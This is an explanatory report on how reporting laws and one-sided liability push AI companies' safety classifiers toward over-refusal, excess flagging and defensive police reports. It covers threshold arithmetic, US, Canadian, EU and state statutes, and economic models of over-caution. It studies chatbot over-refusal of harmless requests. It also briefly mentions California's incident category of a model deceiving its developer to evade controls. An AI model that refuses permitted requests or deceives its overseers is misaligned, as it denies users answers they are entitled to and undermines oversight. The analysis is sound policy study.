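# How reporting duties and liability affect what AI safety classifiers flag, refuse and report

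## How does an AI company decide what to refuse, flag or report?

Companies that offer AI chatbots screen what people type and what the chatbots write back, mostly automatically. A safety classifier is a model that scores a prompt, an answer or a whole conversation for how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is high enough, the company may block the answer, show the conversation to an employee, close the account or tell the police. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) noted that most closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer's servers, come with some mechanism of this sort, such as input and output filters.

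Reporting duties and liability both influence these decisions. A reporting duty requires a company to tell an authority about suspected harm and penalizes it for failing to do so. Liability exposes the company to lawsuits over harm it failed to stop. Liability is one-sided when a company faces heavy liability for harm it missed but little or none for cutting off or reporting harmless users.

### From message to arrest

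OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, explains how the company deals with users who may be violent. A case from the following month shows this process in use. A 25-year-old Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida had been talking to ChatGPT about a girlfriend who left him in March. By May he was writing that he would kill her by the end of the month, and he described waiting for her with a gun outside her gym. Huxiu, a Chinese technology site, reported these details in *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), drawing on the arrest warrant and the Palm Beach Post.

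OpenAI automatically checks its users' content and behaviour with classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps before they answer), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known illegal files. The automatic checks flagged the analyst's messages, and the conversations then went to OpenAI's reviewers.

Those reviewers read a flagged conversation along with its context and the account's behaviour over time. OpenAI uses people here because software can detect a worrying signal without identifying the intent behind it. A thriller writer and a stalker, for example, may type the same sentence. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find that it breaks the rules, or escalate it for closer review. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*, experts working against child abuse review material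 only after a classifier has flagged it. If the same is true for violence, a conversation that scores too low will normally go unread.

OpenAI bans users for serious enough breaches. It disables the account, can ban the same person's other accounts, and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Most cases end without involving anyone else.

A few cases go on to a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts on hard cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It keeps the criteria flexible and doesn't require the user to have named a target, a method and a time, because someone planning violence may not spell it all out in a chat. For users who seem likely to harm only themselves, OpenAI says it instead points them to crisis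 lines, encourages them to see a professional and, for some teenagers, messages a parent.

OpenAI reported the analyst to the FBI, which passed the logs to the county sheriff about six days before the arrest. Detectives compared them with text messages he had sent the woman, and this evidence from outside the chat confirmed that the alarm was real. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation. Other reports are harder to judge. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI also reported to the FBI. The Brazilian authorities accused him of discussing plans to kill his son, and he spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

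### Refusing, flagging, banning and reporting

The company makes four separate decisions here, and a law can press on one while leaving the others alone.

Refusal is more routine than flagging or reporting. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a warning or a blocked answer as the typical response to problematic content, and a ban as a response for very limited circumstances. Some refusals involve no separate classifier, because OpenAI also trains the chatbot itself to refuse requests that would help someone commit violence. In over-refusal, the chatbot refuses a harmless request it should have answered, and the user loses an answer and may never learn why.

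A flag by itself has little effect on the user, except that a stranger may then read the conversation. It takes up the company's reviewers' time. It also leaves a record that the company had a warning, which can look very bad later. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*, for example, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian town where a mass shooting took place, for not alerting police to an account that OpenAI had banned.

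A ban used to be the obvious next step after a refusal, but OpenAI has been adding milder ones. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). People who look for child sexual abuse material will lose access for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). A mistaken pause does less harm than a mistaken ban, so a company that wants to be seen acting can probably use pauses more freely.

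Finally, the company decides whether to make a misuse report, which tells an authority what a user did or plans to do. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement over possible violence between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters, no count of arrests and no number of conversations screened, so an outsider cannot tell whether 200 is many or few. American law permits such disclosures in an emergency, but it requires companies to report child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house. The legal duty cannot explain the whole difference between the two figures, since an abusive image is much easier to recognise than an intention to kill and may well be more common.

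A reporting duty directly affects only this last decision, but a lawsuit by a victim's family can challenge any of the four. The family may argue that the chatbot should have refused, or that the company should have had someone review the conversation, closed the account or called the police.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Automatic decisions of this kind depend on a score and a threshold, which is the score above which the company acts. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a classifier that outside developers can use for free and that returns a score and a separate yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories, from harassment to graphic violence. Someone has to choose the threshold, and it need not be halfway up the scale. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that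 the system had flagged an image for violence at a score of 0.35.

An AI company chooses how strict to be as a matter of policy. OpenAI often launches new models under stricter rules, then adjusts the rules as it learns how people use the models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. It has also announced limits for teenagers asking about firearms that apply even if the question "appears harmless" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*). With those limits, the company is accepting some needless refusals in order to be cautious.

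An imperfect classifier makes two kinds of error at any threshold. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless case that the company flags, refuses or reports. A missed case, or false negative, is a harmful case on which it does nothing. The relative number of each depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. Precision is the share of flagged or reported cases that are truly harmful.

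Suppose a company screens a million conversations and ten of them are dangerous, a base rate of one in 100,000. Its classifier detects 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It catches nine dangerous conversations, misses one, and flags about 1,000 harmless ones. Nine of the 1,009 flagged conversations are dangerous, so precision is just under 1%, even though the classifier sorts 99.9% of all conversations correctly.

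In general, with a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f* among harmless cases:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is tiny, harmless cases make up most of the sum. At the same detection rate, the classifier in the example could wrongly flag only about nine in every million harmless conversations if half its flags were to be correct.

Low precision at the flagging stage is tolerable if someone checks the flags. In the example, the classifier leaves reviewers with nine dangerous conversations among about 1,000, instead of ten among a million. If they recognise all nine and wrongly pass on 1% of the harmless ones, the police receive nine true reports and ten false ones. If they fear blame for a miss and pass on half of the harmless ones to be safe, the police receive the same nine true reports and about 500 false ones. This is called defensive reporting,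 where reviewers report to avoid blame rather than because the case seems likely to be real, and it can happen without any change to the classifier.

### Better classifiers and lower thresholds

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. The first row below repeats the example, and the other three use made-up figures to show the pattern.

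| Setting | Dangerous conversations caught, of 10 | Missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Same classifier, lower threshold | 10 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Same classifier, higher threshold | 6 | 4 | 100 | 5.7% |
| Better classifier | 10 | 0 | 500 | 2.0% |

Lowering the threshold to catch the tenth conversation produces 9,000 more false alarms. The better classifier catches that conversation and halves the number of false alarms.

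OpenAI's new detector for child sexual abuse images, released in November 2026, is an improvement of this sort, though the company used the gain almost entirely to reduce false alarms. It estimated that the new tool would flag 48% fewer images than the old one while finding about as many abusive ones, Newsroom America reported. Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be right. Precision still varies with where a company uses the tool. At fal, an AI media company that tested it early, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At another tester, invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The two figures measure different things, but neither company could have predicted its own result from the other's.

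Overall figures can also hide differences in error rates between groups. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) pointed out that, by OpenAI's published figures, the same tool detected about 61% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. They praised the company for publishing the gap. They argued that fear of criticism or even liability is a major obstacle to such disclosure, and that without published error rates other organisations have little to go on when they set thresholds or decide when to bring in human review.

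Some harms are harder to classify than others. OpenAI rates its free classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how precise the classifier remains as its threshold is lowered to catch more harmful cases. A perfect classifier scores 1. On text, OpenAI reports 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment, which is the lowest score of the 13 categories and one of the categories police would most want reported. Part of the difference may arise because the measure also depends on how common each category is in the test data.

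### Two meanings of calibration

A classifier is well calibrated in the strict sense when its scores match real frequencies, so that one in five of the conversations it scores at 0.2 turns out to be harmful. People also use "calibrate" loosely to mean choosing a system's threshold. A cautious company may set a low threshold and flag many harmless conversations even when the scores are accurate. For example, if it flags everything that a perfectly calibrated classifier scores above 0.01, about 99 in 100 of the conversations just over the threshold are harmless.

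Law mostly affects calibration in the loose sense, the choice of threshold, which a company can change in an afternoon. A fine for failing to report makes missed cases more expensive relative to false alarms, so the company has a reason to lower the threshold. The fine doesn't directly help a model tell a stalker from a thriller writer, though it might over a few years if the company spends more on better classifiers. It might also lead the company to label doubtful training examples as harmful, which would inflate the scores and worsen their calibration in the strict sense.

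### Why older reporting laws matter here

The arithmetic shows how reporting duties and one-sided liability could push AI companies to flag, refuse and report too much. It doesn't show how far companies actually go, or whether the extra reports find enough true cases to justify them. AI companies have published little data on this so far. OpenAI has promised its first regular safety report for early 2027, but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referral counts by country or numbers of bans. Any rise in flags could also have another cause. François and colleagues observe that where regulation is unsettled, reputational risk often remains a key motive for safety measures, so a company may tighten its filters after a scandal even if no law requires it.

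Reporting laws in other fields have a longer track record. Teachers and doctors must report suspected child abuse, banks must report suspicious payments, online platforms must report child sexual abuse material, and in many places therapists have duties concerning patients who threaten others. All of them have to spot something rare from imperfect signs, and can be penalized for staying silent. In some of these fields, researchers can compare the number of reports before and after a law changed, and check how many were confirmed. The comparison with AI is limited because teachers and therapists make their judgments one at a time, so a nervous one adds only a few reports a year. An AI company that lowers a single threshold changes the treatment of all its users at once.

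## What must AI companies report, and what happens if they do not?

Besides reporting misuse by its users, an AI company may have to send a regulator incident reports about failures or harms involving its own AI systems, such as the theft of a model or a death that a system helped to cause.

Most of the misuse reports that make the news concern threats of violence, but US federal law does not require companies to report such threats to the police. The bill now before the Canadian parliament would not require it either.

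### Child sexual abuse material

US federal law requires providers to report the sexual exploitation of children (18 U.S.C. § 2258A, *Reporting requirements of providers*). A provider with "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence must report it "as soon as reasonably possible" to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs. If the offence is only planned or imminent, the provider may report it but doesn't have to.

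The U.S. *Revising Existing Procedures on Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), usually called the REPORT Act, raised the maximum fines several times over. The maximum for a first failure to report was $150,000. It is now $850,000 for a provider with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for a smaller one. For later failures, the maximums are $1 million and $850,000 respectively. Providers must also keep the reported material for a year, up from 90 days.

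The REPORT Act also extended the duty to child sex trafficking and to enticement, which means luring a child into sexual activity. Hash-matching can catch a known image, but a classifier has to infer enticement from a conversation, and it will make more mistakes doing so.

Under the U.S. Code, the fines apply only to a provider that "knowingly and willfully fails" to report. The same section does not require providers to monitor users, and since 2018 it has also specified that they need not "search, screen, or scan for" offences. A company that never scans therefore breaks no law by missing something. The legal risk starts once someone at the company has seen the material.

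From that point, providers have a strong incentive to report. If a reviewer can't tell whether the person in a picture is 17 or 19, the provider might be fined for not reporting it but would almost certainly face no penalty for a mistaken report, because section 2258B shields providers from most civil claims and criminal charges over their reports. They lose the shield for intentional misconduct, malice, some kinds of recklessness or acting for an unrelated purpose, but not for ordinary carelessness. The REPORT Act gave a similar shield to the outside vendors that help the National Center handle the material, but they lose it even for negligence.

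### Canada's bill on violent threats

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced on 10 June, grew partly out of the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited the shooting when he defended the bill before a parliamentary committee, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill would cover large chatbots as well as social media, but its provisions on the police are mild.

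A new Digital Safety Commission would have to publish guidelines on when a company "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, Canada's federal police. The guidelines would concern content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. That threshold is lower than OpenAI's current test of an "imminent and credible" risk, so the police could receive many more reports if the guidelines recommended reporting everything that met the lower threshold.

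Each chatbot operator would also file a digital safety plan. The plan would describe the operator's criteria for notifying the police, "if any", so an operator with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. It would also disclose how many notifications the operator made, to which agencies and in what circumstances, though the public version would leave out the circumstances.

The bill sets firmer requirements for the chatbot itself. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or seriously injure someone, the service must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available, whether or not the threat is credible. An operator that wants to be safe will have its classifier interrupt doubtful cases too, which could affect far more conversations than the police guidelines.

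In some ways, the bill protects social media users better than chatbot users. To reduce harmful content, social media companies need not adopt measures that "unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression". The matching section on chatbots has no such exception. Operators must give chatbot users a tool for complaining that the operator failed to respond to a crisis, but not one for complaining that the chatbot cut off a harmless conversation. A user who was cut off could still write to the commission, which must take freedom of expression and privacy into account when it makes rules and guidelines. Operators also have no general duty to search for harmful content.

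The maximum fine for offences such as defying the commission's orders or lying to it is C$20 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater. For an ordinary breach of the act, the maximum is C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, though each day of a continuing breach counts separately. An operator can avoid both penalties by showing due diligence. Commentators have given different figures for the maximum fine. GALA's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises the Bar for Social Media Platforms*, from a network of advertising lawyers, gives the C$20 million or 5% figure. It also gives a maximum of C$5 million or 1.5% of revenue for individuals, but the bill applies that figure to organisations other than operators.

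Under the bill, failing to notify the police would not be a breach. That could change without another act of parliament, because the bill allows regulations on how chatbots must handle users who express an intention to kill, and the wording looks broad enough to include a call to the police. The scheme is still a proposal. On 5 December 2026 the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can probably pass the version it wants.

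Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting.

### Crisis protocols for chatbots

American states have mostly regulated chatbots by telling companies how to respond to a user in crisis. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve laws that states had passed by September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

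All twelve laws require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. Several also cover violence to others, eating disorders or severe emotional crises. In Colorado, Georgia and Oregon, the company must also have a way to escalate when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. Most of the laws cover chatbots that can sustain something like a relationship, but five define a chatbot broadly enough to include almost anything that simulates conversation.

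These laws affect classifiers more directly than section 2258A does, because a company can't refer users in crisis unless it looks for them. They contain little about accuracy. Oregon requires companies to follow clinical best practices when deciding how to help a user who remains suicidal after a first referral. Hawaii's law and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) require "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts.

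From July 2027, California's SB 243 also requires operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made, without including personal information about users. The office will publish the data. Anyone injured by a breach of the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A needless referral to a helpline is not a breach, so someone who receives one has no claim under the law.

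A second California law goes further to protect children. The governor signed it on 10 September, and most of it takes effect in July 2027 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). If an operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The law does not require the operator to call the police. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and families can sue over actual harm.

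The duty to notify a parent does not apply if the message would put the child at risk of serious harm, for instance because the parent is abusive. Few of the laws discussed here provide so plainly for the harm an alert can do. An operator can also avoid this risk by relying on the crisis line. Large operators must have independent auditors check their compliance by 2029 and send a summary to the state's attorney general, but the law does not require the auditors to count false alarms.

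New York's S9051B, signed on 28 October 2026, restricts what a chatbot may say to under-18s. According to Brinsa (*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, 2026), the law covers twelve categories of chatbot features, from promoting suicide to flattery, and can apply to general-purpose assistants. It may be unclear whether a single bad answer is enough for liability. Brinsa contrasts this with SB 1119, which generally requires "reasonable measures", so a careful company can point to the measures it took.

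In New York, the legal pressure mainly affects what chatbots refuse to do. Brinsa repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier message to warn the child. Adults may be affected too, because by Brinsa's reading every user gets the child's version until the company establishes that they are an adult.

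### Incidents involving the AI itself

California was the first state to require reports about the most advanced models. Governor Newsom had signed the law, SB 53, by October 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), and it took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

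The threshold for an incident is high. Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control over a model counts if it results in death or injury. The law also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines by figures such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No injury is required if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Two developers could easily disagree about whether the same behaviour qualifies. A company that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million.

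New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to alert regulators, and a new office under the Department of Financial Services will oversee them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). The shorter deadline gives developers less time to find out whether an odd event was serious, so some early reports will probably describe events that turn out not to be.

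The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for AI systems and for the models they are built on. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure. Their providers must report a serious incident once they establish a causal link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

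Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the system. Article 73 has little to apply to without those rules.

Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two to 15 days. Signatories must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days. The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2026.

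### The duties side by side

The first table covers alerts about users. Only the American duty to report child sexual abuse material is fully a misuse-reporting duty. Under SB 1119, companies alert a parent or connect the child to a helpline, and notification under the Canadian bill is voluntary.

| | US section 2258A (in force) | California SB 1119 (from July 2027) | Canada's Bill C-34 (proposal) |
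|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Apparent child sexual abuse material, child sex trafficking or enticement | Threat of suicide or self-harm by a child user | Risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person |
| State of knowledge | Actual knowledge | Operator determines that the threat is credible and imminent | Reasonable grounds to suspect |
| Deadline | As soon as reasonably possible | As soon as practicable, for a parent | None set |
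| Recipient | National Center for Missing and Exploited Children | A parent, or a crisis line through the child | Federal police |
| Penalty for silence | Up to $850,000, then $1 million | Up to $5,000 or $15,000 per child, plus lawsuits | None for not notifying police; up to C$10 million or 3% of revenue for an incomplete safety plan |
| Penalty for a needless report | None | None | None |
| Good-faith immunity | Yes, broad | None express | None express |

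The second table covers incident reports, in which the company reports on its own system.

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Original date August 2026; delay proposed | In force | In force | From January 2027 |
| Trigger | Death, serious harm, disrupted infrastructure or breach of fundamental-rights law | Serious incidents; the code adds cybersecurity breaches | Critical safety incident | Safety incident |
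| State of knowledge | Causal link, or reasonable likelihood of one | Awareness that the model was involved | Discovery of the incident | Company has learned of the incident |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office under the Department of Financial Services |
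| Penalty for silence | Set by national law | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Penalty for a needless report | None | None | None | None |
| Good-faith immunity | None express | None express | None express | None apparent |

Every binding duty in the tables carries some penalty for failing to report. None of these laws penalises a company for a needless report made honestly, though a company can get into trouble for lying to a regulator. Separate privacy laws limit reporting somewhat. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally forbids communications services to disclose the contents of messages, but makes an exception for companies that believe in good faith that there is a life-threatening emergency. It is uncertain how far the act covers chatbots, and the exception would protect many honest mistakes.

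The laws differ more in how much they affect detection. Section 2258A and the incident duties apply once a company knows something or has good reason to believe it, so they don't directly set a classifier's threshold. The crisis protocols do affect the threshold, because they require companies to detect troubled users. If legal pressure is lowering thresholds, it may therefore come more from these protocols and from lawsuits than from the reporting duties themselves.

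The state laws could also face a federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law to override many of them. He told the advisers to spare child safety laws, which leaves SB 53 and the RAISE Act more exposed than the rules on children's chatbots. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself; that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

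## Why would one-sided liability lead to more false alarms?

If a regulator can fine a company for failing to report but not for reporting needlessly, the company has a reason to report more. How much more it reports depends on how much each kind of mistake hurts the company. Judging whether the extra reports do more harm than good also requires counting the effects of those mistakes on everyone else, including users.

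### The cheapest threshold

Suppose a classifier gives a conversation a probability *p* of being harmful. Call the cost of a false alarm C_FA and the cost of a missed case C_M, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the company acts on the conversation, it has a chance of 1 − *p* of raising a false alarm, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FA. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C_M. Acting is cheaper when

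*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this rule for classifiers in general. The costs need not be in money, and following the rule often means acting on something that is probably harmless. In Elkan's example, a bank declines a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraud would cost the bank the whole sum, while refusing an honest customer would annoy them.

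Suppose a false alarm does 5 units of harm to society and a missed case does 100. The best threshold for acting is then a score of 5/105, or about 4.8%. Among conversations with exactly that score, about 20 are harmless for each harmful one. Acting on all of them causes about 20 false alarms, which together do 100 units of harm, as much as missing the one harmful case would. Below that score, acting causes more harm through false alarms than it prevents.

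A low threshold isn't in itself an error. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose maker employs several of the researchers. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The language model that screened conversations for the audit had flagged all six, along with five harmless ones, so only 55% of its flags were right. The researchers had deliberately set a low threshold. The flags went to clinicians, and a false alarm took up little more than a clinician's time. The same precision would look much worse if each flag had sent the police to someone's home.

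### When the company's costs differ from society's

Now suppose that the company bears only 0.5 of the 5 units of loss from a false alarm, and the user bears the rest through a lost answer, a closed account or a police visit. If lawsuits make the company bear the full 100 units for a missed case, it minimizes its expected loss with a threshold of 0.5/100.5, or about 0.5%.

When the chance of harm is between 0.5% and 4.8%, the company gains by acting but society loses. Take 1,000 conversations that each have a 2% chance of being harmful, and assume that a report always prevents the harm. Reporting them all prevents 20 harms, which saves society 2,000 units, but raises 980 false alarms, which lose it 4,900. The company avoids 2,000 units in damages and loses only 490 from the false alarms, so it reports them all.

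The result depends on how lopsided the company's costs are, as the following made-up cases show.

| Whose costs | False alarm | Missed case | Cheapest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
| Company with full liability for missed cases only | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5% |
| Company that bears a tenth of both costs | 0.5 | 10 | 4.8% |
| Company with almost no liability | 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
| Company for which false alarms are free | 0 | 100 | 0% |

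Multiplying both costs by the same number doesn't change the threshold, as Elkan pointed out, so a company that bears a tenth of every cost still behaves as society would wish. The company with almost no liability acts only on conversations with at least a one-in-three chance of being harmful, which is far too lax. Some liability for missed cases would improve its decisions, and would lead to too many false alarms only if it pushed the threshold below 4.8%. In the last row, the extreme case, false alarms cost the company nothing, so its cheapest policy is to act on every conversation.

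This assumes that *p* is a true probability, meaning that the classifier is well calibrated. Developers often train classifiers on data with a far higher share of harmful examples than real traffic contains. Elkan gives a formula for correcting the scores. If half of the training examples were harmful, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a real probability of about 8% on a service where one conversation in 100 is harmful, and about 0.009% where one in 100,000 is. A company that forgot this correction would raise many false alarms even without legal pressure.

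### Who pays when harmless speech disappears

Legal scholars reached a similar conclusion about websites long before chatbots. They call the problem collateral censorship, a term Michael Meyerson coined in 1995. Balkin's *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018) defines it as the state threatening one party, such as a social network, to control what another party says there. Losing a few users does a network little harm, but repeated liability for what strangers write could ruin it. Balkin therefore expects it to block too much.

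Any liability for speech makes people hold back, but Wu (2011) argues in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* that intermediaries pose a special problem because they suppress more than the original speakers would. Someone who accuses a company of fraud on a financial message board may have seen the evidence, and may gain a reputation, revenge or the satisfaction of having warned others. The board's operator gets none of these benefits, has little time to check the facts, and earns about the same from advertising if it deletes the post. True accusations are among the riskiest posts to host, so a nervous operator will delete some of them along with the malicious ones.

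C_FA includes the value of the lost speech, but the speaker and the audience bear that loss. This is one reason to think that a company's own C_FA is far below society's.

Chatbots fit the theory imperfectly, because the user writes the question and the company's model writes the answer. Balkin sees no special problem where the firm that faces liability also produces the speech, because a newspaper, for example, has a stake in defending its reporters' work. On that view, a company whose chatbot refuses to answer is more like a publisher being cautious about its own articles than a message board operator being cautious about users' posts.

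But an AI company has much less at stake in a single answer than a newspaper has in a story. If its chatbot refuses to answer a question about safe doses of a drug, the company still earns the same subscription, and the person who needed the answer bears the loss. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* adds that a newspaper can review every sentence before printing it and an AI developer cannot, which arguably makes liability more chilling for the developer. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) also applies to AI the older worry that strict liability leads platforms to over-regulate content. Bans and reports are simpler than refusals because they respond to the user's own words, so the company is acting as an intermediary, much like a message board.

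### Vague standards

So far we have assumed that the company knows exactly what a missed case will cost it. In practice, laws use phrases such as "reasonable measures" or "credible and imminent", and the company learns only later how a court interprets them. Calfee and Craswell studied how this uncertainty affects behaviour, first in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) and again in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). They found two opposing effects.

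Suppose that each missed case does 100 units of harm and that the best policy for society leaves four missed cases a year, because preventing another would cost slightly more than the harm it would avoid. A court will find the company negligent if it has missed more than a certain number of cases, and that number is equally likely to be anywhere between two and six. If the company is found negligent, it pays for all the harm.

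With four missed cases, the company has a 50% chance of paying 400 units, an expected bill of 200. With three, it has a 25% chance of paying 300, an expected bill of 75. The company will therefore spend up to 125 units to prevent the fourth case, although preventing it saves society only 100. The company is too cautious even though the court's errors in this example are balanced around the right answer, because a little extra care makes it less likely to have to pay anything.

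The chance of avoiding a lawsuit has the opposite effect. If only one harm in ten led to a lawsuit, both bills would shrink by nine tenths. The company would then save only 12.5 units by preventing the fourth case, so it wouldn't bother.

In general, let *x* be the level of risk that the company leaves, *x*\* the best level for society, *L*(*x*) the expected harm and *F*(*x*) the chance that a court holds the company liable. At *x*\*, the company's gain from taking slightly more risk is

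[1 − *F*(*x*\*)] *L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*) *L*(*x*\*)

where the marks after *L* and *F* denote rates of change. The term before the minus sign reflects the chance of escaping liability, which encourages carelessness. The term after it reflects the fact that more risk makes liability for the whole harm more likely, which encourages caution. If the total is negative, the company is more careful than it should be.

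In Calfee and Craswell's model, over-caution disappears if a negligent company pays only for the harm beyond what the standard allowed, because falling just short of the standard then costs almost nothing. Damages in a wrongful-death lawsuit aren't limited in this way. In the model, fear of risk also strengthens the incentive to be cautious. A large company could absorb an ordinary award of damages, but it may fear the publicity of a trial far more.

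Whether AI companies are on the cautious or the careless side is therefore an empirical question that their published policies don't settle. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, read 27 public documents from six major American AI companies and found that none of the companies disclosed the specific factual thresholds it uses to decide whether to refer a user to the police. Companies may have reason to want clearer rules. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, note that large corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules if they are clear.

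### Crying wolf

Needless reports also do harm by taking up the time of the people who have to read them. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modeled this problem for banks, which must report suspicious payments. The model is about money laundering, but it could apply wherever a company reports, an agency investigates and the company can be fined for failing to report.

In the model, a bank can pay to check a payment. If it does, it sees a signal that is either high (suspicious) or low, and decides whether to report the payment. If it doesn't, it cannot report the payment, because it has no details to give. The government sees only whether the bank reported, and chooses how hard to investigate. If the government finds laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. If the bank reports an honest customer, it pays only the cost of filing the report.

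Suppose one payment in ten is laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. A payment with a high signal then has a 50% chance of being laundering, and one with a low signal has about a 1.2% chance. If the bank reports only high signals, each report raises the government's estimate from 10% to 50%. If the bank reports everything, a report leaves the estimate at 10%.

The size of the fine determines which of these happens. Suppose checking a payment costs the bank as much as filing a report, and unreported laundering has a 2% chance of being discovered. Under the model's formulas, the bank checks payments and reports only the suspicious ones if the fine is between about 660 and 4,100 times the cost of a report. With a much smaller fine, it doesn't check. With a larger one, it reports every payment, because even a payment with a 1.2% chance of being laundering is too risky to leave unreported.

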